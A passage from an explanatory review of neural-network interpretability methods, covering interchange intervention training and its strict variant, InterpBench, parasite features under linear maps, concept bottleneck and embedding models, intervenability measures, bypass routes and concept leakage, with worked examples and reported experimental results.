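The theorem shows only that some map will work, not that a map fixed in advance will. It therefore does not apply directly to IIT, where researchers choose the sites before training. In the experiments with shapes, swapping plain neurons generally gave the lowest scores, even though the researchers could pick the neurons afterwards. It would be remarkable if an untrained network passed every swap on blocks of neurons chosen beforehand.

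Where the extra computation ends up also matters. When a map makes a random language model pass, the computation is in the map, and removing the map leaves the model as incapable as before. IIT instead trains the computation into the network's own weights, where it remains after training.

The full IIT loss would also rule out the random models. Under any map, swapping an input with itself repeats the ordinary accuracy test, so a network that can't do the task must fail some of these swaps. A random model can reach 100% only on a test set with few or no such swaps.

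However, part of the theorem still holds if the map is moved inside the network. A bird network might recognise species A by the rocks, name every marsh bird correctly and meet the theorem's other assumptions. After one of its layers, one can insert layers that compute the map, followed by layers that undo it, and leave the rest unchanged. On an untouched photograph the new layers cancel out, so the network names the species exactly as before. But the map's variables are now ordinary neurons at fixed, known sites, and swaps on them match the field guide every time, even though the network still recognises species A by the rocks.

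No swap on marsh photographs can settle whether this network has the field guide's structure. Those who equate passing the test with having the mechanism must say it does, because on every photograph, a different value at the wing-colour site would have changed the answer correctly. Sceptics will say the new layers are a detour added to pass the test. Their description seems more natural here, because we know how the network was built.

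The example is limited because ordinary layers may be unable to compute the map that the theorem guarantees, although the maps in the experiments were themselves neural networks. More importantly, the example shows only that such weights could exist, not that IIT would find them. Sceptics can therefore use it to show that zero loss does not guarantee the intended mechanism in ordinary use, but not that IIT usually fails.

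### Allowing only linear maps

The most common reply to the theorem is to go back to linear maps, for which its proof does not work. Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear maps to find causal variables in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks. They knew of no study that had found a non-linearly stored causal variable in a pretrained large language model, though researchers have found some in small recurrent networks.

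In November 2026, several of the people behind the theorem showed in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) that linear maps can also mislead. They start with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, then imagine adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A linear map can still make gender appear to control the verb.

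For example, let g be the gender neuron, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let n be the model's value along its direction for verb number, where a positive value gives a plural verb. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. The map keeps g and replaces n with m = n − 1.5g. For "man", m is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. The intervention then swaps in g = 1 from "woman" and keeps m fixed. Reversing the map gives n = m + 1.5g = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so the verb becomes plural. The swap appears to change only gender, but under this map, changing g while m stays fixed also changes verb number.

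They call this a parasite feature, in which the map joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They found one for gender and verb number in Pythia-1B without adding any neurons, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two dimensions.

Their second case is more worrying because its hypothesis is plausible, whereas nobody would propose that gender controls verb number. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and one hypothesis, from a standard benchmark, is that it uses a variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so copying that variable from the second problem into the first should turn 91 into 81. Rotations alone had failed to find the variable. With the small linear adjustment, swaps on held-out problems had the intended effect much more reliably. But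 when Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions that the map used, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, about the same as after removing two random dimensions. This is strong evidence that the model adds without those dimensions, but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. It also leaves open whether the model stores the carry in some other form.

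IIT on plain blocks of neurons avoids this particular error. Swapping the value of a neuron with no outgoing connections changes nothing else in the network, and there is no map to pass the change on to other neurons.

### Limiting the operations that count

One could restrict which interventions researchers may make on the network, instead of restricting the map. Geiger and colleagues discuss this using a small circuit for the puzzle with two pairs. One of its variables records whether the first pair matches, but has no effect on the answer. Another computes the whole answer directly from all four shapes, and the output copies it. The circuit doesn't seem to use the two-step method of checking each pair and comparing the results.

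Yet under a suitable translation, the circuit does implement that method. To make the circuit behave as if the first pair matched, one sets the idle variable to "match" and replaces the other variable's rule with one that uses only the second pair. Replacing the rule changes how the circuit computes, not just a value inside it. If only changes of value count as evidence, the circuit no longer qualifies as implementing the method.

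Geiger and colleagues do not include this limit in their definition of implementation, which requires only control. They prefer to say that the two-step method explains little about this circuit, because the states involved are not part of how the circuit works. This is a real concession to the sceptics, who mostly want to know how the network works.

The limit changes little for IIT because IIT already intervenes by overwriting the values of neurons. The swaps on the bird network with the inserted layers also overwrite neuron values.

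### Asking for success on new material

A third reply is to require that an alignment work on cases not used to fit it. How strict this requirement is depends on how the new cases differ from the old ones. Sutter and colleagues scored all their maps on held-out pairs, and the random language models still passed when the test sentences were new combinations of names seen in training. Accuracy became low only when the sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

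Geiger and colleagues ask the same of a good explanation. They cite Huang and others (2025), who found that locating causal variables with linear maps helps to predict how a model will handle variants of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers might be given prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

Testing on new material also restores some of the evidential value that a test loses when a network is trained to pass it, because a network that only fits the old swaps is more likely to fail. The bird network with the inserted layers passes every swap at the marsh, but in a forest without rocks it could misidentify species A even without an intervention.

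## The view that a dependable response is enough

On a third view, it is enough that corrections reliably improve a network's answers. A user who only wants to correct the network's mistakes may not need to know what passing a test shows about its inner workings. Engineers can then train for intervenability and measure it, as they do with accuracy, without treating it as evidence of inner structure.

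Researchers who train for intervenability sometimes claim that it provides more than a dependable response. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, write that intervenability can help show whether a network uses a given set of concepts. But their methods are useful without this stronger claim.

### A radiologist corrects one finding

Suppose a network predicts from a knee x-ray whether the joint will need replacing within five years. It gives bone spurs a probability of 0.2, but the radiologist can see spurs on the image. She sets the value to 1, and the predicted risk rises. She could not have entered the right risk herself, because she doesn't know how spurs and the other findings together affect the five-year risk. Laguna and colleagues give this reason for correcting concepts instead of overriding the final prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga adds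 that an expert can't easily give a model the same hint by changing pixels.

The hospital can test the tool on past patients whose outcomes it knows. If the radiologist's corrections reliably bring the tool's predictions closer to those outcomes, she has a good reason to use it for similar patients, regardless of its internal mechanism.

*Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) supports this reading by distinguishing concept interventions from interventions in causal models. It compares a correction to asking an expert for the true values of a few inputs. Under this comparison, a correction can give the network information without revealing how the network works.

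### Measuring the benefit of corrections

Laguna and colleagues define intervenability as the average fall in the network's loss when someone edits its concepts:

intervenability = E[ ℓ(ŷ, y) − ℓ(ŷ′, y) ].

Here y is the true label, ŷ is the prediction before the edit, ŷ′ is the prediction after it, and ℓ is the loss. E is the average over examples and over the edits a chosen strategy would make. One strategy supplies the true values of a random set of concepts, and another favours concepts whose predicted values are least certain. If a correction raises the predicted probability of a patient's true outcome from 0.4 to 0.8, the cross-entropy loss falls from 0.92 to 0.22, so that patient contributes 0.69 to the average.

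The score measures how much a correction reduces the loss, so a worse network can score higher. A network whose loss falls from 0.9 to 0.3 scores higher than one whose loss falls from 0.4 to 0.2, although the second network has a lower loss both before and after the correction. The score is also an average, so it can be high even if a correction made the prediction worse for some patients.

A network that uses the concepts can also get a low score. Laguna and colleagues point out that if its activations already match the true concepts almost perfectly, supplying those concepts will add little.

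### Making a finished network respond

The measure also applies to an ordinary network with no bottleneck, once there is a way to write concepts into it. Laguna and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Fit a probe q that reads the concepts from the activations z at one layer, using a small set of examples with concept labels.
2. Given the desired concept values c′, search for new activations z′ that minimise λ·ℓ(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′). The first term is small when the probe reads the desired concepts from z′, and the second is the distance from the original activations. A larger λ puts more weight on the concepts.
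3. Replace z with z′ and run the remaining layers.

To make these edits more effective, they fine-tune the network. At each training step they supply the true values of a random half of the concepts, edit the activations to match, and train the later layers to predict the right label from the edited activations. They don't maximise the gap, since that could reward a network for being worse before the correction. The probe and the earlier layers stay fixed, so the network encodes its inputs as before and only its response to the activations changes.

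They tested this first on 50,000 synthetic examples with 30 concepts. When those concepts fully determined the label, corrections helped an untuned network but helped a concept bottleneck model much more. Fine-tuning closed most of that gap, and corrections still had a clear effect with only about 50 concept-labeled examples. When the label also depended on 90 unnamed concepts, the fine-tuned network did better than the bottleneck model. Corrections harmed a bottleneck added to an already trained network by the usual method.

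The chest x-ray experiments are closer to the radiologist's case. One dataset, MIMIC-CXR, had 54,276 images and 13 concepts, including fracture, pneumonia and fluid in the lungs. The label was whether the x-ray showed any finding. Supplying the true concepts did not help the untuned network, but it helped the fine-tuned network more than it helped a concept bottleneck model. Fine-tuning also improved predictions when no concepts were supplied. Given one x-ray with a finding and one without, the untuned network ranked them correctly 78.9% of the time, the fine-tuned network 80.8% and the bottleneck model 76.5%.

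This is good evidence that engineers can train a network to respond to corrections, but the task is easy. An x-ray with a fracture has a finding by definition, so a radiologist who had checked all 13 concepts would hardly need the network. Predicting a future knee replacement would be a harder test.

The result is weaker evidence about how the network treats an x-ray that nobody corrects. Laguna and colleagues expected fine-tuning to make the network rely more on the concepts, but they measured the benefit of corrections, not that reliance.

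### Corrections during training

Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced in 2022, include corrections in training from the start. They represent each concept by two vectors computed from the image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent". The label predictor receives the mixture

p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻,

where p is the predicted probability that the concept is present. A correction sets p to 1 or 0. The vectors can also carry details that the named concepts leave out, which helps when the concept set is incomplete.

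The training procedure, RandInt, corrects concepts at random. In the usual setting, each concept has a 25% chance of receiving its true value instead of the predicted one, so the label predictor learns from both. But Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that RandInt does not push a model to perform better as more concepts are corrected, because the penalty for a wrong label is the same however many were corrected. RandInt also treats every concept as equally likely to need correcting.

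Their intervention-aware model adds a policy, a component that learns which concept to correct next. Training starts with some random corrections, then makes up to six more chosen by the policy. Since the true labels are known during training, the researchers can work out which correction would most raise the probability of the right label, and they train the policy to choose it. The loss penalises wrong labels both before and after these extra corrections. The penalty is 1.1ᵀ times as heavy after T of them, or about 1.8 times after all six.

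On the 200-species bird data, this model was about 78% accurate without corrections, compared with 79% for an ordinary concept embedding model. Random corrections to about a quarter of the concepts raised its accuracy by roughly ten percentage points, more than for any of the other models. The policy also helped during training, since a version trained only on random corrections gained less. However, the model also became more responsive to deliberately wrong corrections, because it had learned to follow corrections whether or not they were right.

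In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) later studied what makes corrections effective, using a benchmark they built of cartoon robots of two types, with a known rule linking body parts to type. They found that corrections work when training shapes a concept's representation to predict the label, as RandInt does, and can fail when it shapes the representation only to detect the concept. They also found that accuracy without corrections is a poor guide to how much corrections help. When they prevented a bottleneck from using one concept that it could not detect, its uncorrected accuracy rose, but the gain from correcting every concept fell from about eight points to one or two. Espinosa Zarlenga has since proposed training on the case where every concept is corrected, and argues that extra information in the concepts can then be harmless.

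### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Researchers have also built concept bottlenecks into language models, usually to steer the text they generate. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) tests this by setting the neuron for a concept such as "sport" to a high value and checking whether the model then writes about sport.

Guide Labs trained a language model with eight billion parameters on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that users can strengthen or suppress concepts without retraining the model. Nguyen's *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (2026) shows that they can also combine several concepts while the model generates text.

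Steering measures whether the text changes to match a neuron's setting. Unlike correcting an x-ray finding, it involves no true concept value to restore and no known answer to improve. An online forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model's activations to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts don't affect its decisions. Successful steering partly answers this objection by showing that setting a concept has some effect, but it doesn't show that the "sport" neuron is the reason the model writes about sport without intervention.

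Typed decision models avoid part of this problem. A language model chooses answers to fixed questions, and a developer's rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an AI agent may take its next action. Skirzyński and colleagues count these models as concept bottlenecks. If the rule has access only to the answers, correcting an answer must have the effect the developer specified. It is still unclear how the language model reached the original answer.

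### Following a correction without using the concept

The main objection to inferring anything more from intervenability, as with swaps, is that a model can follow a value written into a site without normally using the site that way. The energy-based concept bottleneck model is built this way. In the version that Skirzyński and colleagues tested, the model predicts the label directly from the image until someone corrects a concept, then predicts it from the concept values. Its accuracy on the robots was 87.3% without corrections and 91.0% when the researchers could correct every concept. The first corrections lowered its accuracy, but with enough corrections it benefited from concepts that its uncorrected predictions did not use.

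A concept embedding model has no such switch, so Skirzyński and colleagues looked for a difference by experiment. They "corrected" models with the models' own answers. For example, if a model gave square feet a probability of 0.6, they rounded it to a yes and entered that as though an expert had supplied it. None of the yes-or-no answers changed, so a model that used only those answers would make the same prediction as before.

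They did this on the robots whose predicted type a correction was most likely to change. The plain bottleneck's accuracy did not change, while the concept embedding model, trained with RandInt, lost 16.4 percentage points. True values raised the embedding model's accuracy on the same robots by 18.0 points. It responded well to real corrections, but its ordinary predictions depended on something that the rounding removed.

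Some of the information that rounding removed may have been uncertainty. The detectors did no better than chance at telling whether a robot had knees, so a probability near 0.5 for knees correctly meant "unknown", and rounding turned it into a confident guess. RandInt probably made this worse, because every value written in during training was true, which encouraged the label predictor to rely on written values completely.

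People who hold the third view can reply that a model should treat an expert this way, because an expert's word ought to count for more than an uncertain guess. That is a fair defence of the model as a tool, but it concedes the objection, because the model's response to a written value then doesn't show how it uses its own values.

This concession matters in practice because the radiologist decides what to correct by looking at the concepts on her screen. If the network relies on something else for its ordinary predictions, it can display 13 correct findings and still give the wrong answer, and she will have no finding to correct.

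### Corrections from people who make mistakes

A model that applies every correction it is given is only as dependable as the person making the corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time. With at most one correction per robot, the plain bottleneck's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 88.6%. When the expert could correct every concept, it rose only to 86.0%, because the extra corrections introduced more errors.

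They also let a language model make the corrections. It was right about 80% of the time overall, as was the expert, but it did no better than chance on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. With at most one correction per robot, accuracy fell slightly, to 83.9%. When the researchers replaced only the model's answers about knees with the expert's, accuracy rose to 88.5%. A corrector's average accuracy is therefore not enough to predict whether its corrections will help.

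Even perfectly accurate corrections can lower a model's accuracy if its concepts came from an automatic labeller. Skirzyński and colleagues compared two bottlenecks on Derm7pt, a set of skin lesion images. One was trained on clinicians' concept labels, and the other took its concepts from an image-and-text model. Correcting every concept raised the clinician-labelled model's accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. In the other model, correcting up to two concepts lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 60.0%, and correcting all of them brought it back only to 68.8%.

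Laguna and colleagues got good results with automatically labelled concepts on everyday photographs. But their corrections came from the same automatic labels used in fine-tuning, whereas a doctor would correct concepts based on what she sees.

The third view therefore needs evidence that corrections help when real experts make them, including experts who are tired or mistaken, and that the corrections rarely harm individual patients. It also needs evidence that corrections still help at hospitals whose images differ from those used in training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested their model with simulated corrections and suggested large user studies as a next step.

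## Computation in parts of the network that training never tests

Someone who only wants corrections to work can ignore the parts of a network that lie outside the sites, but they matter for understanding how the network reaches its answers. Those parts may form a bypass, a route from input to output that avoids the sites. IIT never tests them directly. At each step it overwrites the site of one variable in the causal model, so a neuron that belongs to no site keeps whatever value the base input gives it. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) pointed out this gap and proposed a stricter form of training to close it.

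### Unaligned parts that cancel out

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that should compute 3x + 2. The details here are made up to show how it can go wrong. The causal model works out 3x and then adds 2. The network has one node, a = 3x, aligned with that intermediate value, and two unaligned nodes, n₁ = x and n₂ = −x. Its output is a + n₁ + n₂ + 2. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 2, swaps give these results:

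| Nodes taken from the source | Network's output | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 5 | 5 |
| a | 6 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 8 | 8 |
| n₁ | 3 + 2 − 1 + 2 = 6 | 5 |
| n₂ | 3 + 1 − 2 + 2 = 4 | 5 |
| n₁ and n₂ | 3 + 2 − 2 + 2 = 5 | 5 |

IIT makes only the swap in the second row. Because n₁ and n₂ sum to zero on any base, that swap succeeds for every base and source, and the IIT loss is exactly zero. But swapping n₁ alone changes the output in a way that nothing in the causal model accounts for.

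IIT does penalise simpler bypasses. If a were 2x and one unaligned node supplied the missing x, the network would be right on every ordinary input, but swapping a would give 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 instead of 8. In a network that adds up its nodes, the loss can be zero over all pairs only if the unaligned nodes have the same total on every input.

People who equate passing the tests with having the mechanism can dismiss nodes that always cancel each other out as harmless detail that an abstraction is meant to drop. That seems right as long as the nodes do cancel. But if n₂ can't go below −10, an input of 12 gives 36 + 12 − 10 + 2 = 40 instead of 38, and nothing at the aligned node explains the error.

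### A bypass that passes every single swap

When the causal model has several variables, a bypass can pass IIT without cancelling out. Suppose the bird network has a third, unaligned part that identifies the species from the overall look of the photograph. The network bases its answer on the wing-colour and beak sites unless both conflict with this third part, in which case it uses the third part instead.

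When species A is the base and D is the source, swapping the wing-colour site makes only the wing colour disagree with the overall look, so the network answers C, as the field guide requires. Swapping the beak site succeeds for the same reason. But if the third part takes its state from D while both sites keep their values for A, the network answers D, although the field guide still gives A. Swapping both sites together would also expose the problem, but the 2022 loss includes no such swaps.

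Geiger and colleagues presented a theorem in 2022 that zero IIT loss yields a constructive abstraction, as Beckers and Halpern define it. Gupta disputes this on a web page about *InterpBench* (2024), giving a formal counterexample, written out by the AI model Claude, in which the IIT loss is zero but setting one unaligned unit flips the output. Beckers and Halpern's definition also covers interventions on unaligned units, which correspond to no change in the causal model and so should not change the network's output. Gupta accepts that the proof works for the interventions it considers, which exclude those on unaligned units.

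### Strict interchange intervention training

Strict IIT adds swaps of unaligned nodes. If u is an unaligned node, N_u(b, s) is the network's output on base b when u takes its value from source s, and y_b is the correct answer for b, the strictness loss is

Σ ℓ( y_b, N_u(b, s) ), over pairs of inputs b and s.

The target is the right answer for the base input, because swapping a node with no role in the causal model should not change the output. In the 3x + 2 network, swapping n₁ gives an output of 6 when the target is 5, which adds 1 to the loss under squared error. Training combines this loss with the IIT loss and an ordinary loss on runs without swaps.

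Gupta and colleagues took their causal models from Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer. The mechanism of a compiled transformer is known, but most of its weights are zero, which makes it a poor substitute for a trained one. They therefore trained new transformers to match the compiled ones on 16 small tasks, such as removing repeated tokens, spotting spam keywords and reversing words. The nodes were whole attention heads, which move information between tokens, and whole MLPs, which process each token separately. The new transformers had up to four heads per layer, usually more than the programs needed, so some heads had no assigned role. Gupta and colleagues call the nodes with an assigned role the circuit.

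Training continued until the network scored 100% on validation data for both interchange intervention accuracy and strict interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps of unaligned nodes that leave the output unchanged.

For comparison, Gupta and colleagues trained transformers with the same setup but without the strictness loss. These plain IIT models also reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on validation data. They then swapped every node, inside and outside the circuit, and measured the node effect and the normalised KL divergence. The node effect is the share of swaps after which the output is no longer the right answer for the base. The normalised KL divergence measures how far a swap moves the network's output probabilities away from that answer. It is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if it moves them as far as running the source input would.

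In the plain IIT models, many nodes outside the circuit had large effects on both measures. In the strict and compiled models, nodes outside the circuit had little or no effect, clearly less than those inside it. In 14 of the 16 strict models, no node outside the circuit changed more than about 1% of outputs, and the maximums in the other two were 4% and 9%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the plain IIT models did not correctly implement the intended circuits.

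This is the most direct evidence so far against equating passing with having the mechanism, at least if passing covers only swaps of aligned sites. The plain and strict models had the same tasks, alignment and perfect interchange intervention accuracy, yet they differed in whether the rest of the network affected the answer. People who hold the first view can add swaps of unaligned nodes to the definition of passing, and strict IIT then supports their view. But they would have to give up the claim that zero IIT loss is enough to show that a network has the mechanism.

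### What the strictness loss leaves open

A node can pass every strict swap and still contribute to the output if its contribution is the same on every input. For example, a network could compute 3x + n − 2, where n is an unaligned node whose value is always 4. Swapping n between inputs doesn't change the output, but setting n to zero changes it from 3x + 2 to 3x − 2. Gupta and colleagues note that strict IIT makes unaligned parts constant only on inputs like those of the task, and that these parts may vary on other inputs.

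To check how much this matters, Gupta and colleagues replaced unaligned nodes one at a time with their average value and with zero. Using the average changed at most 9% of any model's outputs. Using zero had no effect on half of the 16 models, but in a model that tracks the balance of opening and closing tokens, zeroing an unaligned node changed 75% of outputs in the median case and all of them in the worst. They accept that their circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", though they add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

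*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to that doubt about zeroing. Geng and colleagues used ten InterpBench models to test scores that rank candidate circuits by how closely each reproduces the full model when values in the rest of the network are replaced. The worse of two circuits ranked higher in 1% to 16% of comparisons, depending on the task, when the replacement values came from other inputs, and in 8% to 70% when they were zeros. The comparison favours values from other inputs, however, because Geng and colleagues also used them to decide which circuit was worse.

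In a harder test, Gupta and colleagues replaced all the unaligned nodes at once with average values. The 14 classification models then got between 63% and 100% of answers right, while a model that computes fractions produced no outputs within 0.05 of the correct value. They attribute the errors to the replacement itself, since changing so many nodes together can put a network into a state it never normally enters.

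The unaligned nodes might also back each other up. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) raised this possibility in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* because the original strictness loss swaps only one unaligned node at a time. In the bird network, two separate parts could recognise the overall look, and their outputs could override the sites only when they match. Swapping one part would make the outputs differ, so the answer would stay the same, but swapping both would change it.

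Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave each unaligned node an independent 50% chance of being swapped at each step, so that training includes swaps of single nodes and of several together. The 3x + 2 network shows why both are necessary, since swapping n₁ and n₂ together hides an effect that swapping either one alone reveals. Anders and Garriga-Alonso had not shown that backups occurred, but Gupta and colleagues adopted the change for 69 further models.

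The ten models that Geng and colleagues tested all come from this later group. When they replaced everything outside the official circuit with values from another input, the circuit gave the same answer as the full model 97.33% to 100% of the time on unseen inputs. This is good evidence that the unaligned parts of those ten models contribute little to the answers on their tasks. It doesn't show the same for the 16 original models, which were trained with swaps of one unaligned node at a time.

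### A second route that swaps can't find

Even strict IIT can't exclude every form of reliance on a bypass. The bird network described earlier answers from the overall look of the photograph and uses its sites only when they conflict with that look. It can pass strict swaps as well as ordinary ones. Swapping the part that recognises the overall look also creates a conflict, so the network uses its sites and its answer stays the same.

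Calling the bypass the real source of this network's answer does more than describe the wiring, even if the answer otherwise always matches the sites, because the difference shows when the sites stop working. If someone sets them to values that the rest of the network can't use, the network might still name the bird correctly from its overall look.

He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, observed something similar in a trained network. They built small language models from separate modules that communicate through a shared channel. One module reads who holds each object, and another reads where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine a fact from each. They tested this by replacing the first module's message with its message from a different input. If the new message names Bill as the holder, the second module should answer with Bill's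 location in the original input. This happened in 97% of cases in the four main models.

They also trained two models with an additional route between the modules. Switching off the channel in these models made it look almost unnecessary, because the additional route could replace it. But transplanting messages still changed the answers as expected if the models were using the channel. Transplanting can show that a site influences the answer, and removing the site can show that the network has another way to reach the answer. Neither result alone shows how much the network uses each route on ordinary inputs.

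### Training the rest of the network to stay out

Strict IIT is also difficult to apply. Gupta and colleagues found that too little weight on the strictness loss left unaligned nodes with some influence, while too much made the network perform worse on swaps at the aligned sites. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) used the procedure on 30 new programs, and only eight of the resulting transformers passed the paper's check that the network reproduces its program.

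All these networks are small, and each does a single task. Gupta acknowledges on a page about *InterpBench* that the method doesn't scale, partly because the number of combinations of nodes grows exponentially. Ten unaligned nodes already give 1,024 possible subsets to swap. Gupta and colleagues also tried freezing the weights outside the circuit and blocking the training signal there, but neither worked as well as the added swaps.

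Researchers mostly use the InterpBench models as answer keys for methods that search a network for its circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested three such methods on 16 of the models. Between 72% and 81% of the errors were connections in the official circuit that a method missed, and the rest were connections that a method included from outside that circuit. This is consistent with bypasses being rare in these models. But the network may not use some of the missed connections, because strict IIT trains nodes to have or lack an effect and doesn't test each connection between them.

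### When the wiring rules out a bypass

Researchers can sometimes rule out a bypass from a network's architecture alone, because no bypass around a site exists if every path from input to output passes through it. A strict concept bottleneck meets this condition unless designers add a residual channel, an extra input that gives the predictor f information the named concepts leave out.

The IIT experiment on digits also meets the condition. Each image is a grid of four handwritten digits. Geiger and colleagues divided an early layer into four quadrants and assigned one to each digit. The quadrants make up the whole layer, and later layers receive information about the image only through them.

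Their experiment on judging how two sentences relate does not meet this condition. The site was BERT's vector of activations at one word, the verb of the first sentence. Later layers also receive the vectors at all the other words, which a swap does not change. With the site in layer 6 or later, interchange intervention accuracy was close to 100%, but the network could still do relevant computation at the other words. A route around the sites can also be part of the design. In the grid-navigation task, the causal model's output depends on the distances to the target and also directly on the command, which specifies how to move. The network therefore needs some route from the command to the output besides the sites for the distances.

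In a transformer, information can bypass the sites even if they include every attention head and MLP in a layer. Each head and MLP adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which also carries the outputs of earlier layers past them. To block every route, the sites have to cover the whole residual stream at every token position.

He and Wu's models suggest that training can leave a channel almost unused when the network has another route to the answer. In their main design, neither module can read the other's facts, and the part that produces the answer can't read the channel directly. Switching off the channel lowered accuracy on questions that need both kinds of fact by 69 to 78 percentage points. In another design, tested on a second task, one module could read all the facts, and the channel went almost unused after training. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among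 Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) includes networks deliberately built with a bypass, so that the output depends on a digit through a separate encoder and does not depend on the assigned site.

Covering a whole layer rules out a bypass, but each site can still hold the wrong content. In the digit experiment, the layer comes so early that each quadrant probably holds a lightly processed piece of the image, and most of the digit recognition happens in later layers. Swapping quadrants of the images themselves during training, with no internal swaps, gave 92.00% interchange intervention accuracy on test images, not far below IIT's 94.85%. Geiger and colleagues also tried sites closer to the output, where the network is more likely to have identified the digits, but found them ineffective.

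The AND network has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Its two sites make up its entire hidden layer, so no computation can bypass them, but the site for x₁ still depends slightly on x₂.

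## Extra information carried inside concept values

A strict concept bottleneck passes only concept values to the predictor, but that doesn't guarantee that the network reasons by concepts. A value between 0 and 1 can encode much more than whether a concept is present or absent, so it can also carry other information from the encoder to the predictor.

A hypothetical network has to tell bird species A from species B using one concept, black wings. Both species have black wings, so the concept can't separate them. But the encoder outputs 0.90 for every A and 0.95 for every B, and the predictor answers B whenever the value is above 0.925. All the values are above 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%, and label accuracy is also 100%. If a birdwatcher confirms that the wings are black and replaces the encoder's value with the true value, 1, the network answers B for every photograph. If half the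 photographs show A, label accuracy falls to 50%.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found a similar failure in trained networks. They jointly trained two bottlenecks on computer-generated images of coloured shapes, with six yes-or-no concepts and 12 possible labels. The networks differed only in λ, the weight on the concept loss, and both got every concept and label right. When the researchers supplied all the true concepts, the network with λ = 0.1 still got every label right, but the one with λ = 0.01 got only about a third of them.

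### Two kinds of leakage

Parisini and colleagues define leakage using mutual information, I(a; b), which is the number of bits that knowing a reveals about b. Let cᵢ be the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ the network's value for it, and y the label.

- **Task leakage** occurs when a concept value reveals more about the label than the true concept does: I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y).
- **Concept-to-concept leakage** occurs when two concept values reveal more about each other than the true concepts do: I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ), with each side scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

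The one-concept bird network has task leakage. The true concept is the same for every photograph, so it carries no information about the species, but the network's value for that concept carries one bit, which is enough to identify the species completely.

Concept-to-concept leakage could occur in the full network with four species and two concepts if its wing-colour value were 0.90 for A, 0.95 for B, 0.05 for C and 0.10 for D. This value would indicate the wing colour correctly but also reveal the beak shape. The predictor could then identify the species from the wing-colour value alone, in which case correcting the beak-shape value would not change the prediction.

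Parisini and colleagues suggest that networks may benefit from such overlap because it provides a second source of information about a concept that the encoder detects poorly. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) treats concept-to-concept leakage as always undesirable, but accepts that well-controlled task leakage can be useful when the named concepts don't determine the label.

### The early experiments

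Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used the same knee x-rays as Koh and colleagues but gave each bottleneck only one of the ten concepts. A single concept should predict the arthritis grade poorly. Predicting the grade from the true value of one concept gave a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained bottlenecks with one concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, hardly worse than the 0.42 they achieved with all ten. Sequential and independent training gave errors much closer to those from the true values.

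Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output. In the bird networks, the maps for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and those for leg colour missed the leg. This happened with independent training too, so pressure to predict the species can't be the only reason. Another possible explanation is that every photograph of a species in this dataset has the same concept labels, so an encoder could recognise the species first and then output its attributes, which reverses the intended order. But the maps are weak evidence on their own, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit bottlenecks. Raman and others later studied whether concept predictions depend on the right part of the image. Parisini and colleagues say that failures of this kind, called non-locality, can result when an encoder can't learn the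 concepts properly, and that a better encoder usually solves the problem.

Sequential training looked safe in the x-ray experiment, since the encoder learns its concepts before the labels are used. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that it can leak extra information too. They trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all 4s and 5s from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. A predictor using them should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

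A concept probability carries extra information because it depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not a 4". Two digits can both clearly not be 4s but lie at different distances from that boundary, so the encoder gives them slightly different probabilities. In this data, the "is a 4" value closely followed the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy. Training did not reward the encoder for leaking information about the digits, but its values contained some anyway, and the predictor learned to use it.

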